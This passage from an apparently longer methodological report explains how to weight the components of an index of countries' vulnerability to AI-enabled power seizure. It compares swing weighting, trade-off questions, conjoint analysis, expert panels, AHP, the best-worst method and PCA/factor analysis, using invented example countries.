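Many people seem to have neither meaning clearly in mind. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments that varied how widely the options differed on each attribute. A weight that compares whole gaps should rise when the gap widens, but the weights people gave directly hardly changed. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) also found that people adjusted their weights too little.

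*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how weighting attributes by their general importance can lead to a bad decision. A buyer is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and gives price a weight of 0.7 because price matters in general. Each attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 10, so the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, although they differ by only $200. The cheapest car wins easily, even though the most expensive has better fuel economy, performance and style. An index that gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100 could have the same problem with any component on which countries barely differ.

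Experts on power seizures may do better. In one of the experiments Monat reviews, people did respond to the range when weighting leadership and interpersonal skills on arbitrary scales they had never seen before. A score for AI exposure would be just as unfamiliar, so experts would have fewer fixed opinions about how much it matters in general.

### Swing weighting and trade-off questions

Swing weighting puts the range into the question. With the invented scores, the question for this index could be:

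> Imagine a country with the highest score found on every component. You can lower one component to the lowest score found in any country: institutional weakness from 80 to 20, civil-military exposure from 80 to 20, elite concentration from 80 to 30, or AI exposure from 90 to 10. Which change would do most to make an AI-enabled seizure harder? Give that change 100 points, then score the other three relative to it.

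These answers clearly refer to whole gaps, so the builder divides each answer by its gap to get a weight per point. A real questionnaire would also have to explain the scores in words. An expert can't judge a fall in AI exposure from 90 to 10 without knowing, for example, what the army has automated at each score and who controls the systems.

In a trade-off question, an expert states how much higher one component must score to offset a lower score on another. Suppose two countries both score 50 on civil-military exposure and on elite concentration. The first scores 70 on institutional weakness and 30 on AI exposure, and the second scores 30 on institutional weakness. The expert states how high the second country's AI exposure must be for the two countries to be equally vulnerable.

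An expert who answers 55 is treating 40 points of institutional weakness as equivalent to 25 points of AI exposure. The ratio is 1.6, which matches the 40 points against 25 in the budget allocation. If the expert answers 80, the ratio is only 0.8, and the builder can ask whether the expert prefers to keep that answer or the budget allocation.

The builder should also repeat the question with a different score for civil-military exposure. This tests whether the trade-off between components is constant, as a weighted sum assumes and as the OECD calls a very strong condition. An expert who thinks AI mainly helps plotters where the army is already exposed will give a different answer the second time, and no weighted sum can represent that view.

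Both kinds of question reduce the neglect of range but don't eliminate it. Monat reports that Fischer's participants scored 0.12 with direct weights, 0.62 with swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions, on a scale from 0 (no adjustment for range) to 1 (full adjustment). With an adjustment of 0.62, the cheapest of Monat's three cars still ranks narrowly first.

Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale in advance at the best and worst values the person can realistically imagine. This would suit an index, since adding a country would not change what a point means. Monat also argues that swing weighting on such a scale would correct for range twice. That seems mistaken, because somebody still has to judge how much a move from one end of the scale to the other is worth.

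Trade-off questions have biases of their own. Fischer found that they produced a higher weight for the most important attribute than the other two methods. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people make trade-offs between an apartment's rent, its distance from work and its distance from the shops. People's middle attribute got an average weight of 0.27 when they compared everything with their most important attribute, and 0.33 when they compared everything with their least important one. That difference of six points out of 100 is larger than the five points that reversed P and R. Combining both sets of answers gave a weight in between, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a reduction in bias, though nobody knows these people's true weights.

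### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis derives the weights from experts' choices, so the experts never have to state a weight. For this index, each expert would see pairs of imaginary countries with different scores and pick the more vulnerable one. In a common version, the builder then fits a logistic regression that predicts the experts' choices from the differences between the two countries' scores. A researcher studying past coups would fit the same kind of regression, but would use the historical record instead of experts' choices and the scores themselves instead of the differences.

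The main drawback of choice-based methods is the number of choices they require. *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare* rates these methods as the least prone to bias, but adds that most such experiments have hundreds of respondents. There may not be hundreds of suitable experts on AI-enabled power seizures. The same review cites a finding that people can make about 20 choices before the quality of their answers declines. A panel of 30 could therefore supply about 600 choices, but these would reflect the opinions of only 30 people.

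Methods that take more effort than asking for weights directly may not change the results much if the direct question is well designed. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 407 people compared three jobs, and direct weights and swing weights ranked the same job first 86% of the time. The direct question also showed how widely the jobs differed on each attribute. *Building a Composite Indicator to Measure Environmental Sustainability Using Alternative Weighting Methods* (Gómez-Limón, Arriaza and Guerrero-Baena, 2020) found no significant differences between weights from dividing points and weights from two methods based on comparing indicators in pairs, but with only 22 experts it could have missed moderate differences. An index builder with little time could still get much of the benefit of swing weighting by printing the lowest and highest scores beside each component.

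### Who counts as an expert

The OECD recommends panels of people who know the whole subject of an index. For example, biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists should weight a biodiversity index. Few people would qualify for an index of AI-enabled power seizure. A scholar of coups knows why soldiers refuse orders but may know little about which of their jobs an AI system could do, and an AI researcher may never have studied a coup.

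A panel can include both professions, but its average weights then depend on how many experts come from each. Suppose coup scholars give 30, 35, 15 and 20 points to institutional weakness, civil-military exposure, elite concentration and AI exposure, while AI researchers give 20, 10, 15 and 55. With five experts from each profession, P scores about 48 and R about 52. Replacing one coup scholar with an AI researcher puts P ahead, at 50.2 to 49.8. The builder could prevent this by counting the two professions equally however many experts each has, but there is no particular reason why an equal split is right.

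Another option is to ask each group only about what it knows. Coup scholars could divide points among the three political components, and AI researchers could help define the scale for AI exposure. This would improve the index, but it would not settle how to weight AI exposure against the political components. That weighting determines the order of P and R, and neither group can judge it well alone.

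People who have studied both coups and AI, such as the researchers at Forethought, are better placed to answer the trade-off questions. But a panel of only these people would be small, and its members would probably have learned much of what they believe from one another. It may be better to have them brief a mixed panel of coup scholars and AI researchers. The scholars could explain how plotters have dealt with loyal army units, and the researchers could explain what current systems can do without human staff. The panel could then answer the questions, discuss the results and answer again. The optional fourth phase is worth the time because the two professions have a lot to teach each other.

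### Whether voters should set the weights

The OECD considers the weights at the top level of an index political. In an index of sustainable development, for example, it sees ordinary voters as the right "experts" to weigh the economic, social and environmental parts against each other. Marttunen and colleagues mention a similar proposal for environmental decisions, in which experts judge the technical details while the public or interested groups weigh the main aims, but warn that lay people may find it harder to grasp everything that a broad aim covers.

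How much AI exposure helps a plotter does not depend on anyone's values. The OECD's rule that voters should set top-level weights therefore seems a poor fit for this index's four components, even though they are its top level. The rule makes sense for sustainable development because the weights there depend on what people value.

The Freshwater Health Index's *Weighting Indicators* (2019) makes a similar distinction for river basins. It recommends surveying experts and the public to weight the services a basin provides, such as supplying water, but advises against this for ecosystem health, where the relative role of each process is an empirical question. By that standard, weights for an index of vulnerability to power seizure should come from people who know about the causes.

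Voters have a stronger claim to decide what the index should measure. They might care more about a seizure by a company than about one by an elected president, or accept more false alarms about their own country to catch a real threat. Asking them to set the weights would also be difficult. The OECD notes that people find it harder to divide a hundred points than to say how concerned they are about a problem, and asking about concern would bring back the confusion between importance and urgency.

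## Expert weights from pairwise comparisons

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), an expert compares two components at a time instead of weighing all four at once to divide 100 points among them. The expert says which of the two is more important and by how much, and a computer calculates the weights from the answers. The answers can contradict one another because the pairs overlap, and AHP includes a measure of how inconsistent they are.

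### From comparisons to weights

Thomas Saaty developed AHP in the early 1970s. The "hierarchy" is a diagram with a goal at the top, criteria below it and the options at the bottom. R. W. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, gives the example of Finland's parliament choosing between a coal plant, a nuclear plant and no big power plant. The goal was the nation's overall welfare, and the main criteria were the economy, health and environment, and political factors. Members had to compare the criteria in pairs, then the parts of each criterion, then the three options under each part.

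For an index of power seizure, the goal is to measure vulnerability, the four components are the criteria and the countries are the options. The countries already have scores, so the builder only needs experts to compare the components.

The expert answers on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means that two components are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. Even numbers are for answers in between. With n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four components require six comparisons.

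Suppose an invented expert considers institutional weakness and civil-military exposure equally important, and rates each at 2 against elite concentration. The expert rates AI exposure at 2 against institutional weakness, 2 against civil-military exposure and 3 against elite concentration. The builder enters these answers in a table, or matrix:

| | Institutional weakness | Civil-military exposure | Elite concentration | AI exposure |
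|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional weakness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Civil-military exposure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Elite concentration | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| AI exposure | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each number in the matrix is the row component's importance divided by the column component's. The matrix is reciprocal, so if AI exposure is 3 against elite concentration, elite concentration must be 1/3 against AI exposure.

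If the answers agreed perfectly, every entry would be the ratio of two weights. Multiplying an entry by its column's weight would then give the row's own weight, and the four products in a row would add up to four times that weight. In symbols, with A for the matrix and w for the list of weights,

Aw = 4w

Real answers are seldom perfectly consistent, so AHP uses weights w that satisfy Aw = λw, where λ may differ from 4. The list of weights w is an eigenvector of A, and λ is its eigenvalue. AHP uses the principal eigenvector, which has the largest eigenvalue, because it is the only one whose entries are all positive.

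A builder can find the weights by repeating one calculation. The builder starts with four equal weights, multiplies each row's entries by the weights of their columns, adds up each row and rescales the totals to sum to 1, then repeats these steps with the new weights. For this expert, the first round gives 0.233, 0.233, 0.121 and 0.414. The second gives 0.227, 0.227, 0.122 and 0.424, and a third leaves those figures unchanged to three decimals.

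With these weights, the invented democracy P scores 50.9, Q scores 50, the fragile state R scores 49.1 and the autocracy S scores 72.1. P and R are again almost tied.

### The consistency ratio

The expert's answers contain one small contradiction. The expert rated AI exposure as twice as important as institutional weakness, and institutional weakness as twice as important as elite concentration. These ratings imply that AI exposure is four times as important as elite concentration, but the expert rated it as only three times as important.

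Contradictions of this kind push the principal eigenvalue, λmax, above the number of components. In this case it is 4.010 instead of 4. The consistency index (C.I.) spreads the excess over n − 1:

C.I. = (λmax − n) / (n − 1) = 0.0104 / 3 ≈ 0.0035

To judge whether that is large, the builder divides it by the random index (R.I.), which is the average C.I. of matrices filled with random answers. R. W. Saaty gives 0.90 for four components, based on a sample of 500 matrices. The result is the consistency ratio (C.R.):

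C.R. = C.I. / R.I. = 0.0035 / 0.90 ≈ 0.004

A ratio of 0 means that the answers are perfectly consistent, and a ratio of 1 means that they are about as inconsistent as random ones. The usual rule of thumb is to accept ratios up to 0.1. Thomas Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, recommends slightly stricter limits of 0.09 for four components and 0.05 for three, while the OECD handbook notes that people often cite 0.2. Saaty argues for 0.1 on the grounds that inconsistency should be an order of magnitude less important than consistency, but that some must remain because people who never contradicted themselves could not learn anything new. This argument rules out limits like 1 or 0.001 but gives little reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.2.

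If the expert changes one answer and rates AI exposure at 1/3 against elite concentration, the answers form a cycle, with AI exposure rated above institutional weakness, institutional weakness above elite concentration, and elite concentration above AI exposure. The eigenvalue rises to 4.855, the consistency index to 0.285 and the consistency ratio to 0.32, more than three times the limit.

| Invented expert's rating of AI exposure against elite concentration | Weights, in the order above | C.R. | P | R |
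|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.12, 0.42 | 0.004 | 51 | 49 |
| 1/3 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.32 | 41 | 59 |

The second row's weights don't represent what the expert thinks. Elite concentration now has a higher weight than institutional weakness, although the expert still says institutional weakness is twice as important.

Thomas Saaty recommends finding the answer that disagrees most with the calculated weights and asking the expert to reconsider it. Here that is the altered answer, which rated elite concentration at 3 against AI exposure even though the two weights are almost equal. Saaty's procedure also calculates the value that would best fit the expert's other answers, in this case a 4 in favour of AI exposure. If the expert won't change the answer, the builder moves on to the next most inconsistent one. If the expert won't change any, Saaty advises postponing the decision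 until the people involved understand the matter better.

Large contradictions are common. In a survey that d'Hombres describes, the Joint Research Centre asked 20 of its scientists to compare eight indicators of technological achievement in pairs, which takes 28 comparisons. Their consistency ratios ranged from 0.011 to 0.455. Some of the scientists were probably careless or tired by the end, but experts might also contradict themselves because they find the question hard, and the ratio doesn't show which.

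### Coherent answers can be wrong

The consistency ratio measures whether an expert's answers fit together. It does not measure whether they are right.

A second expert who gave the opposite answer on every pair, replacing each 2 with 1/2 and each 3 with 1/3, would have the same consistency ratio, 0.004, because reversing every answer leaves the eigenvalue unchanged. But elite concentration would now get the weight of 0.42 and AI exposure would get 0.12, so R would beat P by 67 to 33. Both experts pass the consistency test easily, but they can't both be right. A third expert who answered "equal" to all six questions without reading them would have a perfect ratio of 0.

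Saaty and Tran (2007) accept this point in *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*. They write that "Validity is the goal in decision-making, not consistency", and warn that someone can keep making the answers more consistent while the result moves further from reality.

Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, shows that an expert's answers can be perfectly consistent and still give the wrong weights. Suppose the true weights of four items are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, and an expert knows them exactly but has to answer in whole numbers. The first item is 1.4 times as important as the second, which rounds to 1. The other ratios round to 1 or 2. The rounded answers have a consistency ratio of 0, which means they agree perfectly, but they give weights of 0.286, 0.286, 0.286 and 0.143, so the first item no longer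 ranks above the second and third.

The best evidence that AHP produces accurate weights comes from questions with known answers. In one of Thomas Saaty's tests, people stood beside a light and compared the brightness of four identical chairs at distances of 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards. Saaty reports that the weights from their comparisons came close to those predicted by the inverse square law, even when the judges were children aged five and seven. In another test, an audience of about 30 people estimated how much of various drinks Americans consume. These results show that people can turn what they see or know into reasonable ratios, but they are weak evidence that people can do the same for AI-enabled power seizures, which nobody has seen.

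The ratio is also an imperfect test of coherence. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, argue that if an expert prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the ratio of A's weight to B's should be larger than the ratio of C's to D's. In one of their examples, a person's answers about five options make this impossible:

- The first option beats the third strongly, and the second beats the fourth only moderately, so w₁/w₃ should exceed w₂/w₄.
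- The third beats the fourth moderately, and the first beats the second by less than that, so w₃/w₄ should exceed w₁/w₂.

Multiplying the two inequalities gives w₁/w₄ > w₁/w₄, which no weights can satisfy. Yet the consistency ratio is only 0.03. In other examples, suitable weights exist, but the eigenvector doesn't give them.

Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that this condition covers only direct comparisons, while the eigenvector also reflects indirect ones, such as comparing A with C through B. That explains why the order can change, but an expert might still object to weights that contradict a direct answer. A builder can address this by showing experts the ratios their weights imply. The first invented expert would have little to object to, since the calculated ratios are 3.5 where the expert answered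 3, and about 1.9 wherever the expert answered 2.

### Rank reversal

The longest-running dispute about AHP concerns what happens when someone adds an option. In the standard version, people compare the options in pairs under each criterion, and the scores for each criterion sum to 1. Belton and Gear (1983) showed in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* that adding a copy of an existing option can reverse the order of other options.

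The invented countries can show why. Suppose the builder uses AHP to compare the countries as well as the components, and the comparisons between countries match the ratios of their scores exactly. Each country's score on a component then becomes its share of all the countries' total on that component. The component weights are those of the first expert. Now suppose a fifth country with the same scores as R joins the index.

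| Invented country | Index with four countries | Index after a copy of R joins |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.323 | 0.271 |
| R | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| Q | 0.226 | 0.186 |
| P | 0.224 | 0.202 |

R drops from second place to joint last and P rises from last to second, although neither country has changed and the expert has given the same answers. The copy of R raises the total for institutional weakness from 220 to 300 but the total for AI exposure only from 230 to 240, so a point of institutional weakness shrinks much more as a share of its total. A point of AI exposure therefore offsets more points of institutional weakness than before.

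One of the two replies from Saaty's side is that reversals are sometimes reasonable. Saaty's *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* discusses a woman who slightly prefers hat A to hat B until she finds that the shop has a second hat A. She then buys B because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. In Saaty's figures, A first leads B by 0.6 to 0.4, then trails it by 0.238 to 0.514. But Belton and Gear object to reversals that happen when every comparison stays the same, and here one comparison changes because the woman has changed her mind about how rare hat A is. The hat example also doesn't suit a country index, because a country doesn't become safer when another country resembles it.

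The other, more useful reply is that AHP has an "ideal mode", in which the builder divides each score by the best option's score instead of the total and compares any new option with that same ideal. Saaty and colleagues say that this always preserves the order of the existing options. R. W. Saaty adds that reversals cannot occur when people rate each option against fixed standards. For an index, the simplest solution is to use AHP only for the weights and to score countries on scales that don't change when a country is added.

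Kazibudzki argues that the classic examples of rank reversal prove nothing because they treat AHP scores as exact when they are only estimates. That doesn't remove the problem in the table, because the comparisons between countries there contain no error. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues more moderately that rank reversal does not invalidate the method but means users have to identify the situations the method suits.

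Removing a criterion can also cause reversals. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) describes Finan and Hurley's finding that this can happen even when all the options score the same on that criterion. Suppose a builder gives AI exposure a weight of 0.4 and politics 0.6, divided equally among the three political components, and every invented country scores 50 on elite concentration. P then scores 54 and R 46. Elite concentration seems useless for telling the countries apart, so the builder drops it and divides the 0.6 equally between the two remaining political components. P now scores 48 and R 52.

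Saaty and colleagues blame the rescaling, and in this example they are right. If the builder keeps the component, or drops it without raising the other two weights, the gap between P and R stays at 8 points.

### From words to numbers

When comparing AI exposure with another component of the index, many experts find it easier to call AI exposure "moderately more important" than "three times as important". AHP converts "moderately" into a 3, and critics object that the choice of number is arbitrary.

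Converting words to numbers differently changes the result in the invented example. Suppose the first expert gave every answer in words, and the builder converts "moderate" to 2 instead of 3, and "between equal and moderate" to 1.5 instead of 2. The weights become about 0.24, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.35, and R leads P by 54 to 46, whereas P was slightly ahead on Saaty's scale.

Thomas Saaty defends the scale with the Weber–Fechner law from psychology, under which the smallest change people notice in a stimulus is a constant proportion of it, such as 5% more weight or 5% more light. He shows that if each noticeable step adds the same amount to a person's response, the responses form the series 1, 2, 3 and so on. Saaty and colleagues also complain that people who propose other scales offer neither proofs nor tests on questions with known answers.

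The complaint about testing is fair. The Weber–Fechner argument is less convincing, because it concerns sensations such as brightness and does not show that an expert on coups who says "moderately" means "three times". The builder can avoid the problem by asking for numbers, which AHP also permits. R. W. Saaty allows values such as 1.1 and 1.2 when components are close together, so the careful expert in Kazibudzki's example would not have had to round 1.4 down to 1.

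### What "more important" means

AHP has the same ambiguity about importance as budget allocation. The OECD handbook states that AHP weights represent trade-offs and that reading them as measures of importance could cause misunderstandings. Yet the handbook also describes the method as asking which of two indicators is more important and by how much. The Joint Research Centre's questionnaire likewise asked its scientists, "Which Indicator Do You Feel Is More Important?"

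Saaty and colleagues disagree with the handbook and hold that the weights of criteria do represent importance. They criticise rival methods for treating weights as "scaling constants", which only convert points on one scale into points on another. Their view may make sense for a decision in which people compare everything in pairs, but it doesn't help an index builder, because weights act as trade-offs in a weighted sum whatever the expert meant by them.

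If the first expert compared whole gaps between countries rather than single points, correcting for this lowers the weight on AI exposure from 0.42 to 0.35, and R leads P 54 to 46.

A consistency ratio gives no warning of this confusion, since an expert can be perfectly consistent about a vague idea of importance. R. W. Saaty does warn that the wording of the question can influence the answers, and that the expert must know from the start what the goal is. A better question for this index would put the ranges into each comparison:

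> Which would do more to make an AI-enabled power seizure harder: lowering AI exposure from 90 to 10, or lowering institutional weakness from 80 to 20? How many times as much would it do?

This is swing weighting in pairs, with AHP's check on consistency added.

### The best-worst method

Three comparisons would be enough to fix the weights of four components, but AHP uses all six possible pairs. The extra comparisons reveal errors and help average them out. The number of comparisons grows quickly as the list gets longer, which is one reason d'Hombres recommends AHP only for fewer than ten indicators.

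The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei proposed in 2015, is a shorter variant. The expert names the most important component (the "best") and the least important (the "worst"). They then compare the best with each of the others, and each of the others with the worst, on the same scale from 1 to 9. The comparison between best and worst is in both sets, so n components require 2n − 3 comparisons.

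| Components | Best-worst method | AHP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 8 | 13 | 28 |
| 10 | 17 | 45 |

The first invented expert would name AI exposure as the most important component and elite concentration as the least. The expert would give the same five answers as before, rating AI exposure 2 against institutional weakness, 2 against civil-military exposure and 3 against elite concentration, and rating each of the two middle components 2 against elite concentration. The only missing comparison is between institutional weakness and civil-military exposure.

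A computer then finds the weights that minimize the largest gap between any answer and the corresponding ratio of weights. For this expert, that gap is 0.21. The ratio of AI exposure to elite concentration is 3.21 instead of 3, and the other four ratios are 1.79 instead of 2. The weights are 0.23, 0.23, 0.13 and 0.41, almost the same as in AHP, and P leads R by 50.1 to 49.9.

The method also makes some contradictions less likely. An expert who has just called AI exposure the most important component and elite concentration the least important is unlikely to then say that elite concentration is three times as important as AI exposure. Comparing components with both the most and the least important one may also reduce the anchoring that Sun and colleagues found in trade-off questions.

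The best-worst method checks consistency less thoroughly than AHP. The expert never compares the middle components with each other, so the builder can't see contradictions between them. Naming the wrong component as best or worst also distorts the weights more than one wrong answer in AHP, because every later comparison involves one of those two components.

With only four components, the best-worst method saves each expert just one comparison, and the expert has to choose the best and worst components first. AHP's extra check is probably worth the additional comparison here. The best-worst method would be more useful for weighting a long list of indicators within one component. With eight measures of institutional weakness, for example, it would save each expert 15 comparisons.

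## Weights from principal components and factor analysis

Expert panels take time to organise, and a different panel would give different weights. An index builder can avoid both problems by computing the weights from the country scores. The usual methods are principal components analysis (PCA) and factor analysis, which use patterns in how the components vary together. Kovacic's Joint Research Centre slides, *Step 5 Weighting methods*, list the Social Progress Index among the well-known indices with PCA weights.

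Anyone with the scores and the code will get the same weights, which is an advantage over an expert panel. Meng (2025), in *2025 Southeast Asia Eleven Nations Influence Index Report*, objects that indices based on expert scoring are hard to reproduce, and computes every weight by algorithm so that governments can update the index without consulting anyone. Statistical weights could also end double counting. If the three political components overlap, their correlations will show it, and the builder won't have to decide whether politics is one component or three.

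### How PCA works

PCA begins with the correlations between the components. For the four invented countries they are:

| | Institutional weakness | Civil-military exposure | Elite concentration | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional weakness | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.68 |
| Civil-military exposure | 0.96 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.86 |
| Elite concentration | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.39 |
| AI exposure | −0.68 | −0.86 | −0.39 | 1 |

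The computer standardises the scores and then looks for the weighted sum that varies most from country to country. Larger coefficients would always increase the variation, so PCA requires the squares of the coefficients to add up to 1. The winning sum is the first principal component. The second principal component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. (A principal component is a weighted sum of the index's components, so the two terms mean different things.)

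As in AHP, the coefficients are the principal eigenvector of a matrix, but this matrix holds correlations instead of an expert's judgements. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one principal component. The eigenvalues add up to 4 because each of the four standardised index components has a variance of 1. In the example they are 3.34, 0.66, 0 and 0, so the first principal component accounts for about 84% of the variance and the second for the remaining 16%. Real data would give four eigenvalues above zero, but the example is simpler because the invented country Q lies exactly halfway between P and R.

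On standardised scores, the first principal component is

0.54 × institutional weakness + 0.54 × civil-military exposure + 0.47 × elite concentration − 0.44 × AI exposure

Multiplying each coefficient by the square root of 3.34 gives its loading, which is the correlation between that index component and the first principal component. The loadings are 0.99, 0.99, 0.87 and −0.80. The first principal component thus mostly contrasts fragile states that have little AI with well-governed states that have a lot.

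### A negative weight on AI exposure

Kovacic turns the first principal component into weights by dividing each loading by the sum of the loadings. In the Social Progress Index, the four measures of environmental quality have loadings of 0.88, 0.83, 0.78 and 0.47, which become weights of 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.16. The same step in the invented example gives weights of 0.48, 0.48, 0.42 and −0.39.

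| Weights applied to the invented scores | Weight on AI exposure | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component, signs kept | −0.39 | −3 | 50 | 103 | 63 |
| First principal component, coefficients squared | 0.19 | 36 | 50 | 64 | 70 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 71 |

If the signs are kept, AI exposure counts as protection, so a country would score as less vulnerable if its president took personal control of more military AI. The fragile state R, which has almost no AI, scores above the scale's maximum and overtakes the autocracy S.

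Many builders square the coefficients instead. The squares add up to 1, so they can serve directly as weights of 0.29, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.19. AI exposure now counts in the right direction, but only because a square can't be negative. Squaring discards the PCA result that AI exposure runs opposite to the other components. It would also hide a mistake if the builder had entered one component upside down, so that higher meant safer, because the negative coefficient that signals the error would become positive.

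The size of the weight is no more meaningful than its sign. AI exposure gets 0.19 because it has a fairly strong negative correlation with the political components. If high AI exposure went with good governance even more consistently, its weight would rise. Without the invented autocracy S, every correlation would be exactly 1 or −1 and the squared coefficients would all be 0.25.

The second principal component is closer to what the index is supposed to measure. Its loadings are 0.61 on AI exposure, 0.50 on elite concentration, 0.17 on institutional weakness and −0.12 on civil-military exposure, so it is high where AI exposure and elite concentration are both high. S scores far higher on it than the other three countries. But a builder who keeps only the first component, because it explains the most variance, discards this one.

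### Factor analysis and the Technology Achievement Index

When an index has many indicators, its developers often keep several principal components and use them as the factors in a factor analysis. The OECD handbook demonstrates this with the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight indicators, using data for 23 countries.

Factor analysis assumes that each indicator is a weighted sum of a few unmeasured common factors plus something specific to that indicator:

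indicator = (loading₁ × factor₁) + (loading₂ × factor₂) + … + specific part

The first step is again to check the correlations. Internet use and electricity consumption correlate at 0.84, for instance, while university enrolment correlates at no more than 0.33 with any other indicator. If all the correlations are weak, the indicators probably have no common factors and the method can't supply weights.

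The builder then decides how many factors to keep. The eigenvalues are 3.3, 1.7, 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The most common rule, the Kaiser criterion, drops any factor with an eigenvalue below 1, because such a factor explains less variance than a single indicator. That leaves three factors. A cutoff of 0.7, which some researchers prefer, leaves four, and a requirement to explain 90% of the variance leaves five. The OECD keeps four. It estimates how uncertain the eigenvalues are by resampling the countries 1,000 times, and adds that four factors fit the idea that there are four main categories of technological achievement, which is the kind of judgement about the concept that the statistical method was meant to avoid.

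The next step is to rotate the factors, because before rotation most indicators load on the first factor and the other factors are hard to interpret. Rotation, usually by a method called varimax, turns the axes so that each indicator loads heavily on as few factors as possible. The four factors together still explain 87% of the variance, but each factor's share changes. Internet use, electricity and schooling now load mainly on one factor and patents on another, while university enrolment is almost the only indicator that loads heavily on a third.

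Finally, the builder squares the loadings, because a squared loading is the share of an indicator's variance that the factor explains. University enrolment has a loading of 0.96 on its factor, which squares to 0.92. Dividing this by the total variance the factor explains, 1.19, gives 0.77. Multiplying by 0.17, the factor's share of the variance that the four factors together explain, gives about 0.13. Rescaling all eight weights to add up to 1 raises university enrolment's weight to 0.16.

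The OECD then repeats the analysis but extracts the factors by maximum likelihood instead, which finds the loadings that make the observed correlations most probable.

| Indicator | Weight with principal components | Weight with maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Royalties | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Internet | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Technology exports | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Telephones | 0.08 | 0.15 |
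| Electricity | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Schooling | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| University enrolment | 0.16 | 0.02 |

University enrolment drops from one of the largest weights to almost nothing when maximum likelihood replaces PCA on the same data. PCA is designed to account for all the variance, so an indicator unrelated to the rest can get a factor of its own and a large weight. Maximum likelihood is designed to account only for the variance that indicators share. The four common factors explain just 15% of the variance in university enrolment, so the method treats the other 85% as specific to that indicator and gives enrolment hardly any weight.

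AI exposure could end up in the same position. If it had no correlation with the political components in real data, a builder who kept two principal components would give it about as much weight as each political component, while one who fitted a single common factor would give it none. No one could tell from the scores which builder was right about power seizures.

The signs of the loadings are also a problem in the Technology Achievement Index. Technology exports have a loading of −0.64 on the factor shared by internet use, electricity and schooling, and 0.56 on the factor for patents. The procedure is supposed to assign each indicator to the factor where its loading is highest. The OECD puts exports with patents, where the loading is smaller in absolute value but positive. This seems sensible, but it is another judgement that doesn't follow from the statistics alone.

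### Double counting remains

The OECD says that weights from these methods only correct for overlap between correlated indicators, but its own example barely corrects for it. To calculate the weight for university enrolment, the builder divides the indicator's squared loading by the factor's explained variance, then multiplies by the factor's share of the total. That share is the same variance divided by a constant, so the two steps cancel out, and each weight is proportional to the indicator's squared loading, however many other indicators load on the same factor.

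Internet use, electricity and schooling overlap more than any other three indicators. Their PCA weights add up to 0.37, compared with 0.375 under equal weights, so PCA corrects for their overlap by about half a percentage point.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the three political components were perfectly correlated and that AI exposure was uncorrelated with them. If the builder keeps two principal components, all four components have loadings of 1 and get weights of 0.25, so politics still counts three times. If the builder keeps only the first, each political component gets a third of the weight and AI exposure gets none. The first principal component gives overlapping components more weight because it maximises variance, and components that move together add the most to the variance of a sum.

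A builder could fix this case by giving each factor an equal share of the index. But that would be equal weighting by groups, with the groups derived statistically, and the builder would still have to decide how many factors to keep.

Merging redundant indicators by hand is simpler. In *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index*, Bouka and Moulaye Ismail (2026) measured how fragile the container shipping links of 185 economies are. The average quality of a country's links and its number of partner countries had a rank correlation of about 0.99, so they averaged the two into one of three equally weighted dimensions. They used PCA weights only to check the result.

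### Why variation is a poor guide to risk

Even if these methods removed all double counting, they would still measure the wrong thing. The index's weights should reflect how much each component adds to the risk of a seizure, but PCA describes how the components vary together across countries. The OECD handbook acknowledges that a weight from PCA or factor analysis is "not a measure of the theoretical importance of the associated indicator".

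Weights from these methods depend on the correlations between indicators. If researchers discovered that AI makes it ten times easier to seize a state than anyone had thought, the weights would stay the same because no country's scores would change. The weights would change if cheap AI spread quickly through fragile states and altered the correlations, even though AI would be just as useful to a plotter as before.

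A larger sample would make the estimated correlations between an index's components more precise, but correlations don't measure how much each component matters to vulnerability. Rules of thumb for the sample size PCA needs range from three countries per indicator to ten, and some researchers want at least 200 cases however many indicators there are. The OECD's example, with 23 countries and eight indicators, falls just short of the lowest ratio. An index of vulnerability to power seizure with four components and nearly 200 countries would easily meet most of these rules.

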